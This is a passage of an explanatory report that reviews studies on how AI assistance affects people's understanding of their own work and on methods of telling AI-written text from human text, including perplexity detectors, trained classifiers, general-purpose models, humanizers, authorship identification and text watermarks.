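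The gap varied widely with the type of question. When students had to pick their own code from two equivalent versions, chatbot users were right 96% of the time and agent users 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On questions about the purpose of a piece of code, they scored 86% and 63%. But on questions about what would happen if the code were changed, the groups scored about the same, 75% and 74%. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these last questions may have been too easy. All the students then had to extend their games without the agent, and the two groups again did about equally well. The agent users seem to have started with better code but understood it less well, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

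Balepur and colleagues had no group without AI in their web game experiment, so every student could truthfully have ticked a box marked "I used AI", although the two groups differed a great deal in how well they understood their code. They had no such group partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

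Two smaller experiments found little average difference. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an existing web application, first without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and then with it. With Copilot, their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2. Their average comprehension score fell from 7.86 to 7.27 out of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. The students always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, so familiarity may have hidden a loss of comprehension. Fifteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

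In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 students realistic tasks in the codebase of a web shop, which had nearly 250 files. Some students could use ChatGPT for the first task, and nobody could use outside help for the second. After each task, the students sketched how the system fitted together and answered questions about it. Oertel and colleagues summarize the study as finding no major difference in comprehension between the students who could use ChatGPT and the others.

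In the best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. According to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*, 83% of the ChatGPT users failed to quote accurately from an essay they had finished minutes earlier, compared with 11% in each of the other groups.

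That huge difference is in memory for wording. The hydrologist with the Portuguese notes might be unable to quote a single sentence of her paper and still defend every figure. Kosmyna and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found the weakest connectivity between regions in the ChatGPT group. Weaker connectivity may be related to effort, but it does not show whether the writers could defend their arguments. Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. In a commentary, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that the results should be interpreted more conservatively.

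### Differences among people who used AI

Individual participants can differ widely from their group's average. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their assisted group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
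| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by group size, these scores average about 51%, which implies that the unaided group averaged roughly 66%. Half of the assisted participants used AI in ways that went with scores at or above the unaided average, and the other half scored far below it. The groups are so small that one or two different participants could have changed any row.

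The participants who scored 86% and those who scored 39% both had the assistant write their code, but the higher-scoring group then asked questions about it. A perfect detector would give both groups' programs the same label, because those questions do not appear in the code.

Reviewing the code was also associated with better understanding. Qiao and colleagues split their students at the median comprehension score and compared how each half had used Copilot. The upper half returned to inspect code after writing or inserting it 10.8 times on average, and the lower half 2.3 times. The lower half spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's replies, against 8% for the upper half, so reading the replies evidently did not make up for working less with the code. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, the seven who sometimes accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions. The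 six who sometimes typed another prompt instead, which accepted the pending changes automatically, averaged 62%. Both averages were below the chatbot users' 84%.

Checking that code works is different from understanding it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants ran the tests about as often with the model as without it, and ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One said "Tests pass, zap, done" and left the rest to "my future self". The lowest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's table relied on the assistant to do their many checks. Retyping the assistant's code doesn't seem to help much either, since participants who typed it out by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

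In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Oertel and colleagues measured heavy reliance by how much of the final code came from the model and how much of each participant's prompts was copied from the task description. Participants who scored higher on either measure tended to find errors more slowly, and those who scored high on both were slower than the two effects added together would predict. Copying the description presumably lets a person get a solution without working out what the problem is.

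Alakmeh and colleagues describe a similar range of people. Their "self-sufficient" developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out, and "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI, understood little and struggled without it. Comparing average scores had hidden these differences. But the researchers derived the three types from the same sessions, including the comprehension questionnaires, so the types only describe how these 21 people varied. Researchers would need a new sample to test whether the types predict anything.

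### Cause and correlation

Shen and Tamkin decided at random who got the assistant, so their result is good evidence that access to it caused people to learn less. The same goes for the agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. But nobody assigned the habits at random. The people who reviewed changes file by file had also scored higher on a web programming quiz before the experiment, with 71% against 60% for those who accepted changes automatically. Accepting changes automatically was still associated with lower comprehension after adjusting for that quiz, but the comparison included very few people. Qiao and colleagues stress that good programmers may be more inclined to inspect code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. A teacher who makes everyone ask the model for explanations therefore can't count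 on scores of 86%.

A teacher who only wants to predict which students understand their work needs a correlation between AI use and understanding, whatever its cause. The correlation must hold among people who choose for themselves whether to use AI, but in these experiments the researchers mostly made that choice. Shen and Tamkin cite a course in which the weaker programmers were more likely to seek AI help. In such a course, AI use would be a stronger sign of poor understanding than its causal effect suggests. Among scientists writing in a second language, it could be a much weaker sign, since many would use AI only for help with the English.

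Skill may matter more than AI use. In Oertel and colleagues' data, participants who rated their programming ability one point higher on a five-point scale took 37% less time per error found. Writing the code alone instead of with the model reduced that time by 22%.

### How much AI use should change an estimate

Shen and Tamkin's gap of 0.74 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.70, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. This is better than guessing, but poor for a measure meant to replace an examination.

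Suppose that one third of unaided authors in a course would fail a test of understanding, roughly the share that Lehtinen and colleagues found among beginners, and that using AI lowers every author's score by the same amount. With a drop as large as Shen and Tamkin's, about 62% of AI users would fail. With Qiao and colleagues' drop, which was about 0.19 standard deviations and may be due to chance alone, about 40% would. A teacher who assumed that no AI user understood their work would be wrong about 38 to 60 of every 100 AI users, and would still miss the third of unaided authors who don't understand theirs.

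Those figures compare people who used AI with people who did not. Where nearly everyone uses AI, learning that a student used it adds little information. If 94% of a class use it, as in the 2026 survey of British undergraduates, about 60% of the class would fail the test, assuming the larger effect. Even then, learning that a student used AI would raise that student's estimated chance of failing only from 60% to 62%.

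This evidence comes mainly from short coding tasks that used older models and tested people soon afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do more of the work to reduce learning further. Researchers have months to get to know a paper they are writing, although tests have also found gaps in their understanding of their own papers. The New York University students who could not explain their submissions show that the problem is real, but without a comparison group we cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

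It is reasonable to treat AI use by itself as a modest reason to doubt that the author understands the work, enough to justify a few questions but never a conclusion. Evidence that the author pasted the assignment into a model and submitted the first answer unread is a stronger reason for doubt. Evidence that the author questioned the model about its output and reworked the result should largely remove the doubt. A teacher would have to get either kind of evidence from chat logs, drafts or the author, not from a detector. Participants in experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues judged their own understanding fairly well, but they had no grade to lose by admitting a gap.

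## Judging from the finished text whether AI wrote it

AI use is weak evidence that an author doesn't understand her work, but literary prizes and journals that require disclosure may still need to know whether she used it. Often they have only the finished text. Software can assess the text by measuring how predictable its words are, applying a classifier trained on human and AI writing, or prompting a general-purpose model to classify it.

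### Measuring how predictable the words are

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so it can also score existing text. A detector runs a passage through such a model and records the probability the model gave each token in the passage. The detector then combines these probabilities into perplexity, the inverse of their geometric mean.

Suppose the scoring model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This means its uncertainty at each word was about the same as if there were 2.8 equally likely words. If the middle two words had been less likely, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1, the perplexity would be about 8. Models tend to write likely words, so the detector labels a text as AI-written if its perplexity falls below some cutoff.

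The detector doesn't have the prompt, which is a problem because a model asked for a limerick about a tax auditor who keeps eels will use words that look surprising to anyone who hasn't seen the request. Binoculars, a free detector, tries to correct for this by dividing the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under another model. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with others that the scoring model might have put in their place. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses "burstiness", which is how much the surprise varies across the text.

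Human writing can be predictable too. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged essays by non-native writers of English much more often than essays by native writers. People writing in a second language tend to choose common words and familiar constructions, which language models rate as highly probable. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) lists this study among the work that made researchers worry about detectors.

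It is harder to say how much of the bias remains. Pangram's *Model Card* (2026) for version 3.3 of its detector reports fewer false positives on non-native English than the previous version had. When it announced version 3.3, Pangram acknowledged slightly more false positives on human text put through Google Translate. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the company puts AI translations outside the scope of version 4.1. An editor whose authors often write in a second language must rely mostly on the company's own claims, and should not run the detector on translations.

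Predictability has also become a less reliable sign of AI writing in some recent text. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two current models rewrite 38 passages from 2026 US government news releases and speeches in a stereotyped AI style. In distinguishing the rewrites from the originals, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, where guessing would give 0.5. Both methods therefore usually ranked the rewrites as more human than the originals, and Wang and colleagues do not know why.

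The same methods do much better when a model writes from scratch than when it rewrites a human's text. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% to 94% of directly generated text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text. They caught only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

### Training a classifier on examples

Pangram does not use perplexity. It is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples, and a developer can build such a classifier in four steps:

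1. Collect human texts, preferably from before ChatGPT's release, so that there is little doubt about who wrote them.
2. Have various models write a counterpart to each one, with the same topic, length and format.
3. Train the network to predict which text in each pair is which.
4. Search a large pool of human texts for ones that the network wrongly flags, add them to the training data, and train again.

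Pangram says repeated rounds of the last step, called hard-negative mining, pushed its false positive rate towards zero, according to Epoch AI. Pairing human and machine texts stops the network from telling them apart by topic or length, but it can still use other shortcuts. Wang and colleagues cite research in which line breaks alone separated human from machine text in several collections of scientific writing.

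The developer also has to choose a cutoff for flagging text as AI-written. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called ProseLens on about 842,000 web documents, then set its cutoff so that it flagged 1% of about 80,000 separate human documents. They used Pangram to label the documents as human or AI. This costs much less than asking the writers, but ProseLens may have learned some of Pangram's mistakes.

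Trained classifiers vary widely in accuracy. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarizes a test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, in which open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI, while Pangram made almost no errors. According to Chicago Booth, the three commercial detectors in the test (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) each wrongly flagged less than 1% of human text. People probably disagree about whether detectors work partly because they have tried different ones.

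Epoch AI tested the same three products in the versions available in June 2026. The human-written sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, all published before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When models wrote on similar topics from a brief prompt, each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages.

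The detectors did worse when the models imitated a particular author's style. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest, and about a quarter of the imitations got past Pangram and GPTZero. FICS's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026) describes a University of Florida study in which commercial detectors could not tell AI text from human text after a simple change to the generating model. Patrick Traynor, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that institutions "really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions". His conclusion is consistent with low false positive rates, because a detector can be right about nearly every human text and still miss AI text from a writer who is trying to avoid detection.

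### Asking a general-purpose model

A teacher can also paste an essay into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. This used to work badly. Wang and colleagues cite an early study in which ChatGPT recognized human text well but missed most AI text. The blogger n8programs points out in *AI Has an Eye for AI* that models don't remember what they have written, so even a chatbot that wrote the essay can only judge it by how it reads.

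Language models have very quickly become better at judging from a text alone whether AI wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same prompt with one text at a time, no web access and no samples for comparison. Each model had to list observations, each with a quotation and a reason, and then estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of the ideas and how much of the prose came from AI. An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as AI. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time. Calling every document human would have been correct 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in late 2026.

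Checking 1,000 documents with an average length of 751 words cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

A model can distinguish AI text from human text well and still be unsafe to use on students. Wang and colleagues tested Jev, a model built to choose between stated options, on 92 human-written government passages and AI rewrites of them. Jev separated the two with an AUC of 0.94, but at a cutoff of 0.5 it labeled 24% of the human-written passages as AI.

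Models can explain their verdicts, which a trained classifier usually can't, but an explanation may cite evidence that hardly affected the verdict. That is a reason for teachers to be cautious about quoting one at a hearing. Desai and colleagues found that in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. But when they changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the prompt without changing the dates.

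### Human, AI and reworded text

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 did very well in the largest recent test of AI-text detectors. Desai and colleagues compared detectors' verdicts on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, covering peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and academic writing. Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted to be human-written, Carbon flagged one as AI and Pangram flagged none.

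One of the twelve authors works at Pangram, which also gave the project free credits, and another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The main finding doesn't favor Pangram, since it is that general-purpose models now match Pangram at a fraction of the price. However, the trusted texts exclude all non-English text and web pages that looked machine-translated. Even with no errors in 9,687 texts, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,200, by the usual 95% bound. The test is therefore too small to confirm the rate Pangram claims for version 4, which is one error per 24,000 documents according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026).

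A few months earlier, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. They had Gemini 3 Flash reword each abstract on its own, reword it with the full article at hand, and write a new abstract from the article. Pangram 3.2 flagged none of the 2013–15 originals. When Gemini reworded the abstracts without the full article, Pangram flagged 64% of the 2013–15 ones and 80% of the 2023–25 ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

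The results of the two studies agree wherever they tested the same kind of text.

| Text | Pangram version | Share flagged | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted human text | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | Desai and colleagues |
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 3.2 | 0 of 306 | Karr and colleagues |
| Fully AI text | 4.1 | 97% | Desai and colleagues |
| Abstracts a model wrote from the article | 3.2 | 97% | Karr and colleagues |
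| Published abstracts a model reworded | 3.2 | 64% (2013–15), 80% (2023–25) | Karr and colleagues |

The pessimistic result comes from the last row. Desai and colleagues have no comparable result because they did not score Pangram on reworded text. In their datasets, any human text that has passed through a model is labelled AI prose, including a set of texts in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The two definitions give the same lightly edited document different labels, so a score would have measured the disagreement over definitions.

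Karr and colleagues use AI rewording to represent the help that guidelines allow, and conclude that honest editing is riskier than cheating. But their prompt told the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, which goes well beyond fixing punctuation. The flags on reworded abstracts would mislead an editor only where the rules let authors use a model to reword their own text this much.

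Newer versions do not solve this problem. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on abstracts from Karr's data that a model had generated from human-written ones, and it flagged 96%. It also flagged 55% of a collection of essays after a model had made only minor corrections. According to The Decoder, Pangram's developer claims that version 4 can tell lightly polished text from fully AI-generated text, so an institution that allows polishing should check which label the detector gave, not just whether it flagged the text.

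### Why a flag on a recent abstract is hard to interpret

Pangram also flagged 15% of the untouched 2023–25 abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Karr and colleagues call these flag rates rather than false-positive rates, because nobody knows which of the researchers used AI.

The rates varied by field. Pangram flagged 2% of recent abstracts in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher for texts with many long words and academic vocabulary, and suggest that detectors work unevenly across disciplines. This doesn't fully explain the differences, because theologians used long words in 2013 too, and Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts. The abstracts alone can't show whether theologians now use AI for abstracts more than chemists do, or whether people have started to write more like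 the models whose prose they read every day.

Testing detectors on old text avoids the uncertainty about who wrote it, but tells us less about people writing now. In a small test of new writing, Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members write 50 short stories in person, each from an outline of a model's story, without seeing the story itself. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of their stories as AI. When Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 on human prose written from AI ideas, it got 4% wrong. The writers in the first test may have picked up some phrasing from the outlines, and 50 stories are too few to fix a rate. But even 4% is far higher than one in 24,000, which should worry anyone who plans to use a detector on writers who may have only brainstormed with a chatbot.

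### What humanizers do to detection, and to the facts

A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors label it human. Karr and colleagues ran their abstracts through one and scored them again. Pangram then flagged only 1.5% of the AI versions of the older abstracts and 3.4% of the AI versions of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged about 4%. A student who had a model reword her own abstract would therefore be far more likely to be flagged than one who had a model write it and then used a humanizer.

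Such rates go out of date quickly because detector companies train on the humanizers' output. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* (2026) reproduces older results in which Binoculars caught 30% of humanized text, GPTZero 35% and Pangram 73%. A version of Pangram trained on humanized examples caught 94%. The Decoder reports the company's figure for Pangram 4 as 98.8% across 13 common humanizers.

The November audit by Wang and colleagues includes newer scores from a public leaderboard. In October 2026, the leaderboard ran 33 AI texts through 11 commercial humanizers and submitted the results to seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average probability that a text was human-written ranged from 0.13 for the least successful humanizer to 0.96 for the most successful. The lowest-scoring tool has the same brand name as the one that had defeated both of Karr's detectors, but the versions, texts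 and scoring methods differ, so the two results don't measure a drop in performance. The scores do suggest that whether humanizers beat detectors depends on the tool, and that no general answer will stay true for long.

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether rewriting tools preserve the facts in a text. They wrote a program that lists the numbers, names and quoted passages in a text and checks whether each one is still there after the rewrite. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the 20 documents that contained any. The tools preserved quoted passages least well, and none kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word.

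Only 6 of those 15 passages were statements by named people, so the damage is a little less serious than it sounds. The rest were terms, sample phrases and questions, which a writer can often reword without making the text false. The researchers also used AI systems, not people, to check the program's accuracy, and in one of those checks about one flagged change in six was not real. Still, the tools altered at least one number or name in 11% to 58% of the documents. The tools that evaded detection best tended to keep fewer details, but the relation was too uncertain to rely on.

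An editor who can't tell whether an author used a humanizer can still look for this damage. If the bus report gives 11% in the text and 14% in the table, or its quote from a nurse doesn't match the interview notes, the teacher can ask about the error, whatever caused it, without accusing anyone.

### Judging where the ideas came from

The detectors described so far assess wording, even when the institution cares about ideas. In August 2026 Pangram flagged an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the article, saying it expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process.

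Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IdeaLens, to judge whether a document's ideas came from AI. A language model first reduces the document to an outline in which each item has a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of the content. For training, another model paraphrases the outline to remove any phrases left over from the original. IdeaLens is then trained to predict Pangram's verdict on the original document from the outline alone. This works only if the ideas and the wording of most training documents came from the same source, so they left out documents that Pangram labelled as mixed.

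Researchers tested IdeaLens and Pangram 4 on documents that models wrote from human plans of increasing detail. When the models were given only a topic and had to supply the ideas, IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents. When they were given a full outline of a human document, IdeaLens flagged 7%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92%. Of the 50 stories that people had written from AI outlines, IdeaLens flagged 68% and Pangram flagged 8%.

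General-purpose models can also recognize whether a text's ideas came from AI, but their accuracy varies much more from model to model than when they judge prose. Desai and colleagues report 90% accuracy for GPT-6.1 Sol across their full collection, compared with 87% for IdeaLens. But on the stories with AI ideas in human prose, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the source of the ideas 98% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%.

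IdeaLens gave the ideas in Druckenmiller's article a 98% probability of coming from AI. Rajendhran and colleagues say this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote it. Even if the prediction is correct, Gigot could be right about the opinion, because people often adopt other people's arguments.

Teachers have another reason to be careful with idea detection. IdeaLens tends to classify an idea as AI-generated when it cites numbers or methods without the context needed to check them, or claims more than its evidence supports, and weak students do both. Its false positive rate on the trusted human texts was only 0.21%, so this may seldom matter in practice, but a flag on a vague essay could easily reflect the student's own vague thinking rather than AI use.

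### Naming the human author

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name a text's author. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public. Given the conference's public list of reviewers, it was right on 76% of a sample. It identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by the most active users.

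Asking a model to name a text's author won't catch students who hand in someone else's essay, because models recognize only people whose writing was probably in their training data. Given 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it, Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of them. Few students have published enough for a model to recognize their writing.

A school could instead compare an essay with the student's own earlier work. Dycke and colleagues define a version of AI detection in which a passage counts as AI-written if its phrases do not appear in a collection of the author's previous writing. This would work better for a novelist with ten books than for a first-year student, whose writing ought to change during the course.

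Models' ability to identify authors from their writing is mostly a threat to journals. If an editor pastes an anonymous review into a chatbot to ask whether AI wrote it, the provider receives a text that a model may be able to trace to the reviewer. Having a model paraphrase the review first reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. On a set of 398 private reviews, paraphrasing lowered two models' success rate at identifying the author from about 41% to about 15%.

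### The theoretical limit, and longer samples

Researchers have argued since 2023 over whether better models will eventually make detection impossible. The argument that they will starts from two probability distributions, one over the texts people might write and one over the texts a model might write. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

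Any detector amounts to a choice of which texts to flag. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch no more than 11% of AI texts. Applying the same limit at every cutoff gives a ceiling on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1 the ceiling is 0.595, and with a TV of 0 it is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A better detector can't exceed these ceilings, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need.

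Small differences between AI and human text add up over a longer sample. Suppose 60% of AI paragraphs end on a short summarizing sentence, compared with 40% of human ones. Someone who guesses from a single paragraph will be right 60% of the time. If the paragraphs are independent, going by the majority of 25 will be right about 85% of the time, and going by the majority of 101 about 98%. As long as the two distributions differ at all, enough text will separate them. Dycke and colleagues roughly agree. They accept that detection gets harder as models come closer to human language, but hold that it remains feasible.

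The reply is mathematically sound, but it helps a teacher less than it seems to. Paragraphs by one author are not independent. A person who likes summarizing sentences will use them throughout, so checking more of her work will only raise the detector's confidence in a wrong answer. An abstract is also much shorter than 101 paragraphs. A teacher could pool a student's essays from a whole year, but only if the student wrote them all in the same way, which is often what the teacher is trying to find out.

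So far, though, the distributions have not converged in this way. Models have improved enormously since 2023, yet detectors catch more of their ordinary output. In Desai and colleagues' tests, more capable models were also much better at recognizing AI text. Developers don't train chatbots mainly to write like a randomly chosen person, and chatbots' style remains recognizable. Epoch AI's style-imitation results may be a better guide to the limit, since those models were imitating a particular human distribution, and in scientific writing they often came close enough.

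### What a perfect detector would leave unknown

Even a detector that made no errors would be correct only under a particular definition of AI-written text. The sentence "The difference was not significant" is the same whether a student typed it or a model generated it, so analyzing the sentence alone can't reveal its origin. Dycke and colleagues describe one definition that counts such a sentence as human no matter who produced it, because it already appears in human writing.

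Suppose the detector correctly shows that a model produced every word of section three of the bus report. The student might have written the section in Spanish and had the model translate it. She might have given it two pages of notes and asked for clean paragraphs. Or she might have uploaded the regression table and typed "write the results section". Two of these methods could even produce identical English text. Her department may allow translation, have no rule about notes, and forbid having a model write the results from a table.

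The report doesn't include what the student gave the model or what she asked it to do. The teacher would have to find that in the student's chat history or work it out from her drafts.

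## Tracing origin through watermarks, writing records and disclosure

Chat histories and drafts are useful evidence because authors produce them while writing. AI companies have also begun to watermark text as their models generate it, using a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a matching test can find later. Some word processors log the writing as it happens, and teachers and journals can ask authors to declare what help they had.

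### A watermark made of favoured words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to watermark text as a model writes it. Before the model picks each word (strictly, each token), a program uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary at random. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every word in one part, called the "green" list. The split changes at each step, so no word is always green and readers don't notice the watermark. When only one word fits, its score is usually so far ahead of the others that the bonus makes no difference.

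Someone with the key can rebuild every split and count the green words. Call the number of words tested T, the share of the vocabulary on each green list γ, and the number of green words found g. A person who doesn't have the key will land on green words only by chance, about γT times, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

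z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the tester finds 80, z is 30/6.1, or about 4.9, and only about one unmarked passage in 450,000 would score that high. If the author then rewords the passage and 58 green words remain, z drops to about 1.3. Roughly one unmarked passage in nine would score at least that high, so the result is almost no evidence of a watermark.

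A watermark is much easier to detect in a longer text, because chance variation in the number of green words grows more slowly than the number itself. If 40% of the words are green, z is 2.4 at 50 words, 4.9 at 200 and 9.8 at 800. The formula also assumes that each word is independent evidence. A human author who repeats a stock phrase twenty times may by chance repeat the same green words twenty times, so a careful tester counts each pair of words only once.

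### Why rewording removes it

An author who replaces a word without knowing the key has a one in four chance of picking a green one. She also spoils the check on the next word, because its green list depended on the word she removed. If she replaces half the words at random, only a quarter of the neighbouring pairs survive. The expected green count then falls from 80 to 50 + 30/4 = 57.5, close to the 58 in the example.

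Watermarks that use more of the preceding text are more fragile still. If each choice depends on the four words before it, replacing a quarter of the words leaves only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the positions intact. This may help explain why replacing words made textGrain, the watermark OpenAI announced in October 2026, harder to detect. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, gives the results of OpenAI's tests on passages of 400 tokens (about 300 words). The detector found the watermark 92% of the time before editing, 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% when they replaced 25%.

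Earlier results seem more encouraging, but they are reported as AUC, which can be fairly high even when a test performs very poorly at a strict cutoff. In 2023, researchers had GPT-3.5 and purpose-built tools paraphrase watermarked text, and the test still separated it from unmarked text with an AUC above 0.85 at 200 tokens. If reworded passages average 58 green words and unmarked ones average 50, the AUC is about 0.82, but a tester who flags only 1% of unmarked passages would catch about 16% of the reworded ones.

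### SynthID-Text and the watermarks now in use

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. The program draws candidate words from the model's own probabilities and uses a key to choose between them in a knockout tournament, without adding a bonus to any word. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. The program draws twice and uses the key to assign each word a 0 or a 1. If "grey" gets the 1 and "overcast" the 0, "grey" wins unless both draws were "overcast", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. With the numbers reversed, its chance falls to 25%, and with equal numbers it stays at 50%. Averaged over all keys, "grey" is chosen as often as it would be without the watermark. A tester with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text contains more 1s than chance would produce. The full system runs several rounds with new numbers each time, so each word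 can provide more evidence.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of this method. It also describes two quality tests by Google DeepMind. Gemini users gave a thumbs-up to similar proportions of marked and unmarked answers, and human raters who compared such answers side by side saw no difference. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* reports a remaining worry that watermarking may reduce precision, since a model should in theory choose the word that fits best. Ratings of ordinary chat answers can't rule out harm in a contract, where one near-synonym may be wrong.

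textGrain also shifts the odds between plausible words, but it lets OpenAI limit how much of the model's freedom of choice the key uses up. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison.

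Three large companies now have text watermarks in their products, with rather different coverage.

| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can test a text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Text from the Gemini app and website | Google's public checks take images, video and audio, but no text |
| Anthropic | Text from its current Claude models, worldwide | Approved organizations, including educational ones |
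| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, in a rollout announced in October 2026; elsewhere, API text if the customer switches the mark on | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

When Google released its SynthID-Text watermarking method as open source, The Decoder reported that Google was using it in Gemini. Google's documentation doesn't make clear whether text from its API is also watermarked. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control word choice.

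Watermarking has large gaps. A student in Toronto who asks ChatGPT for an essay will probably get unmarked text, while a student in Lisbon may get marked text from the same request. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Each company also has its own key, so a teacher would need access to every company's test. If she ran three tests that each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked essays, about 3% of those essays would be flagged at least once.

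### What a positive or negative result means

A watermark applies only to words the model chose. If the hydrologist has Claude translate her Portuguese notes, Claude chooses every English word and the paper carries the full mark, although every idea and figure is hers. If she writes in English and asks Claude only to correct her grammar, the mark may be too faint to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that companies could mark their own press releases as AI text just by having Claude clean them up. As Anthropic puts it, the test cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this."

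Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, told 樊 that a watermark is a lead for further checking and can't show how much of a text came from a person.

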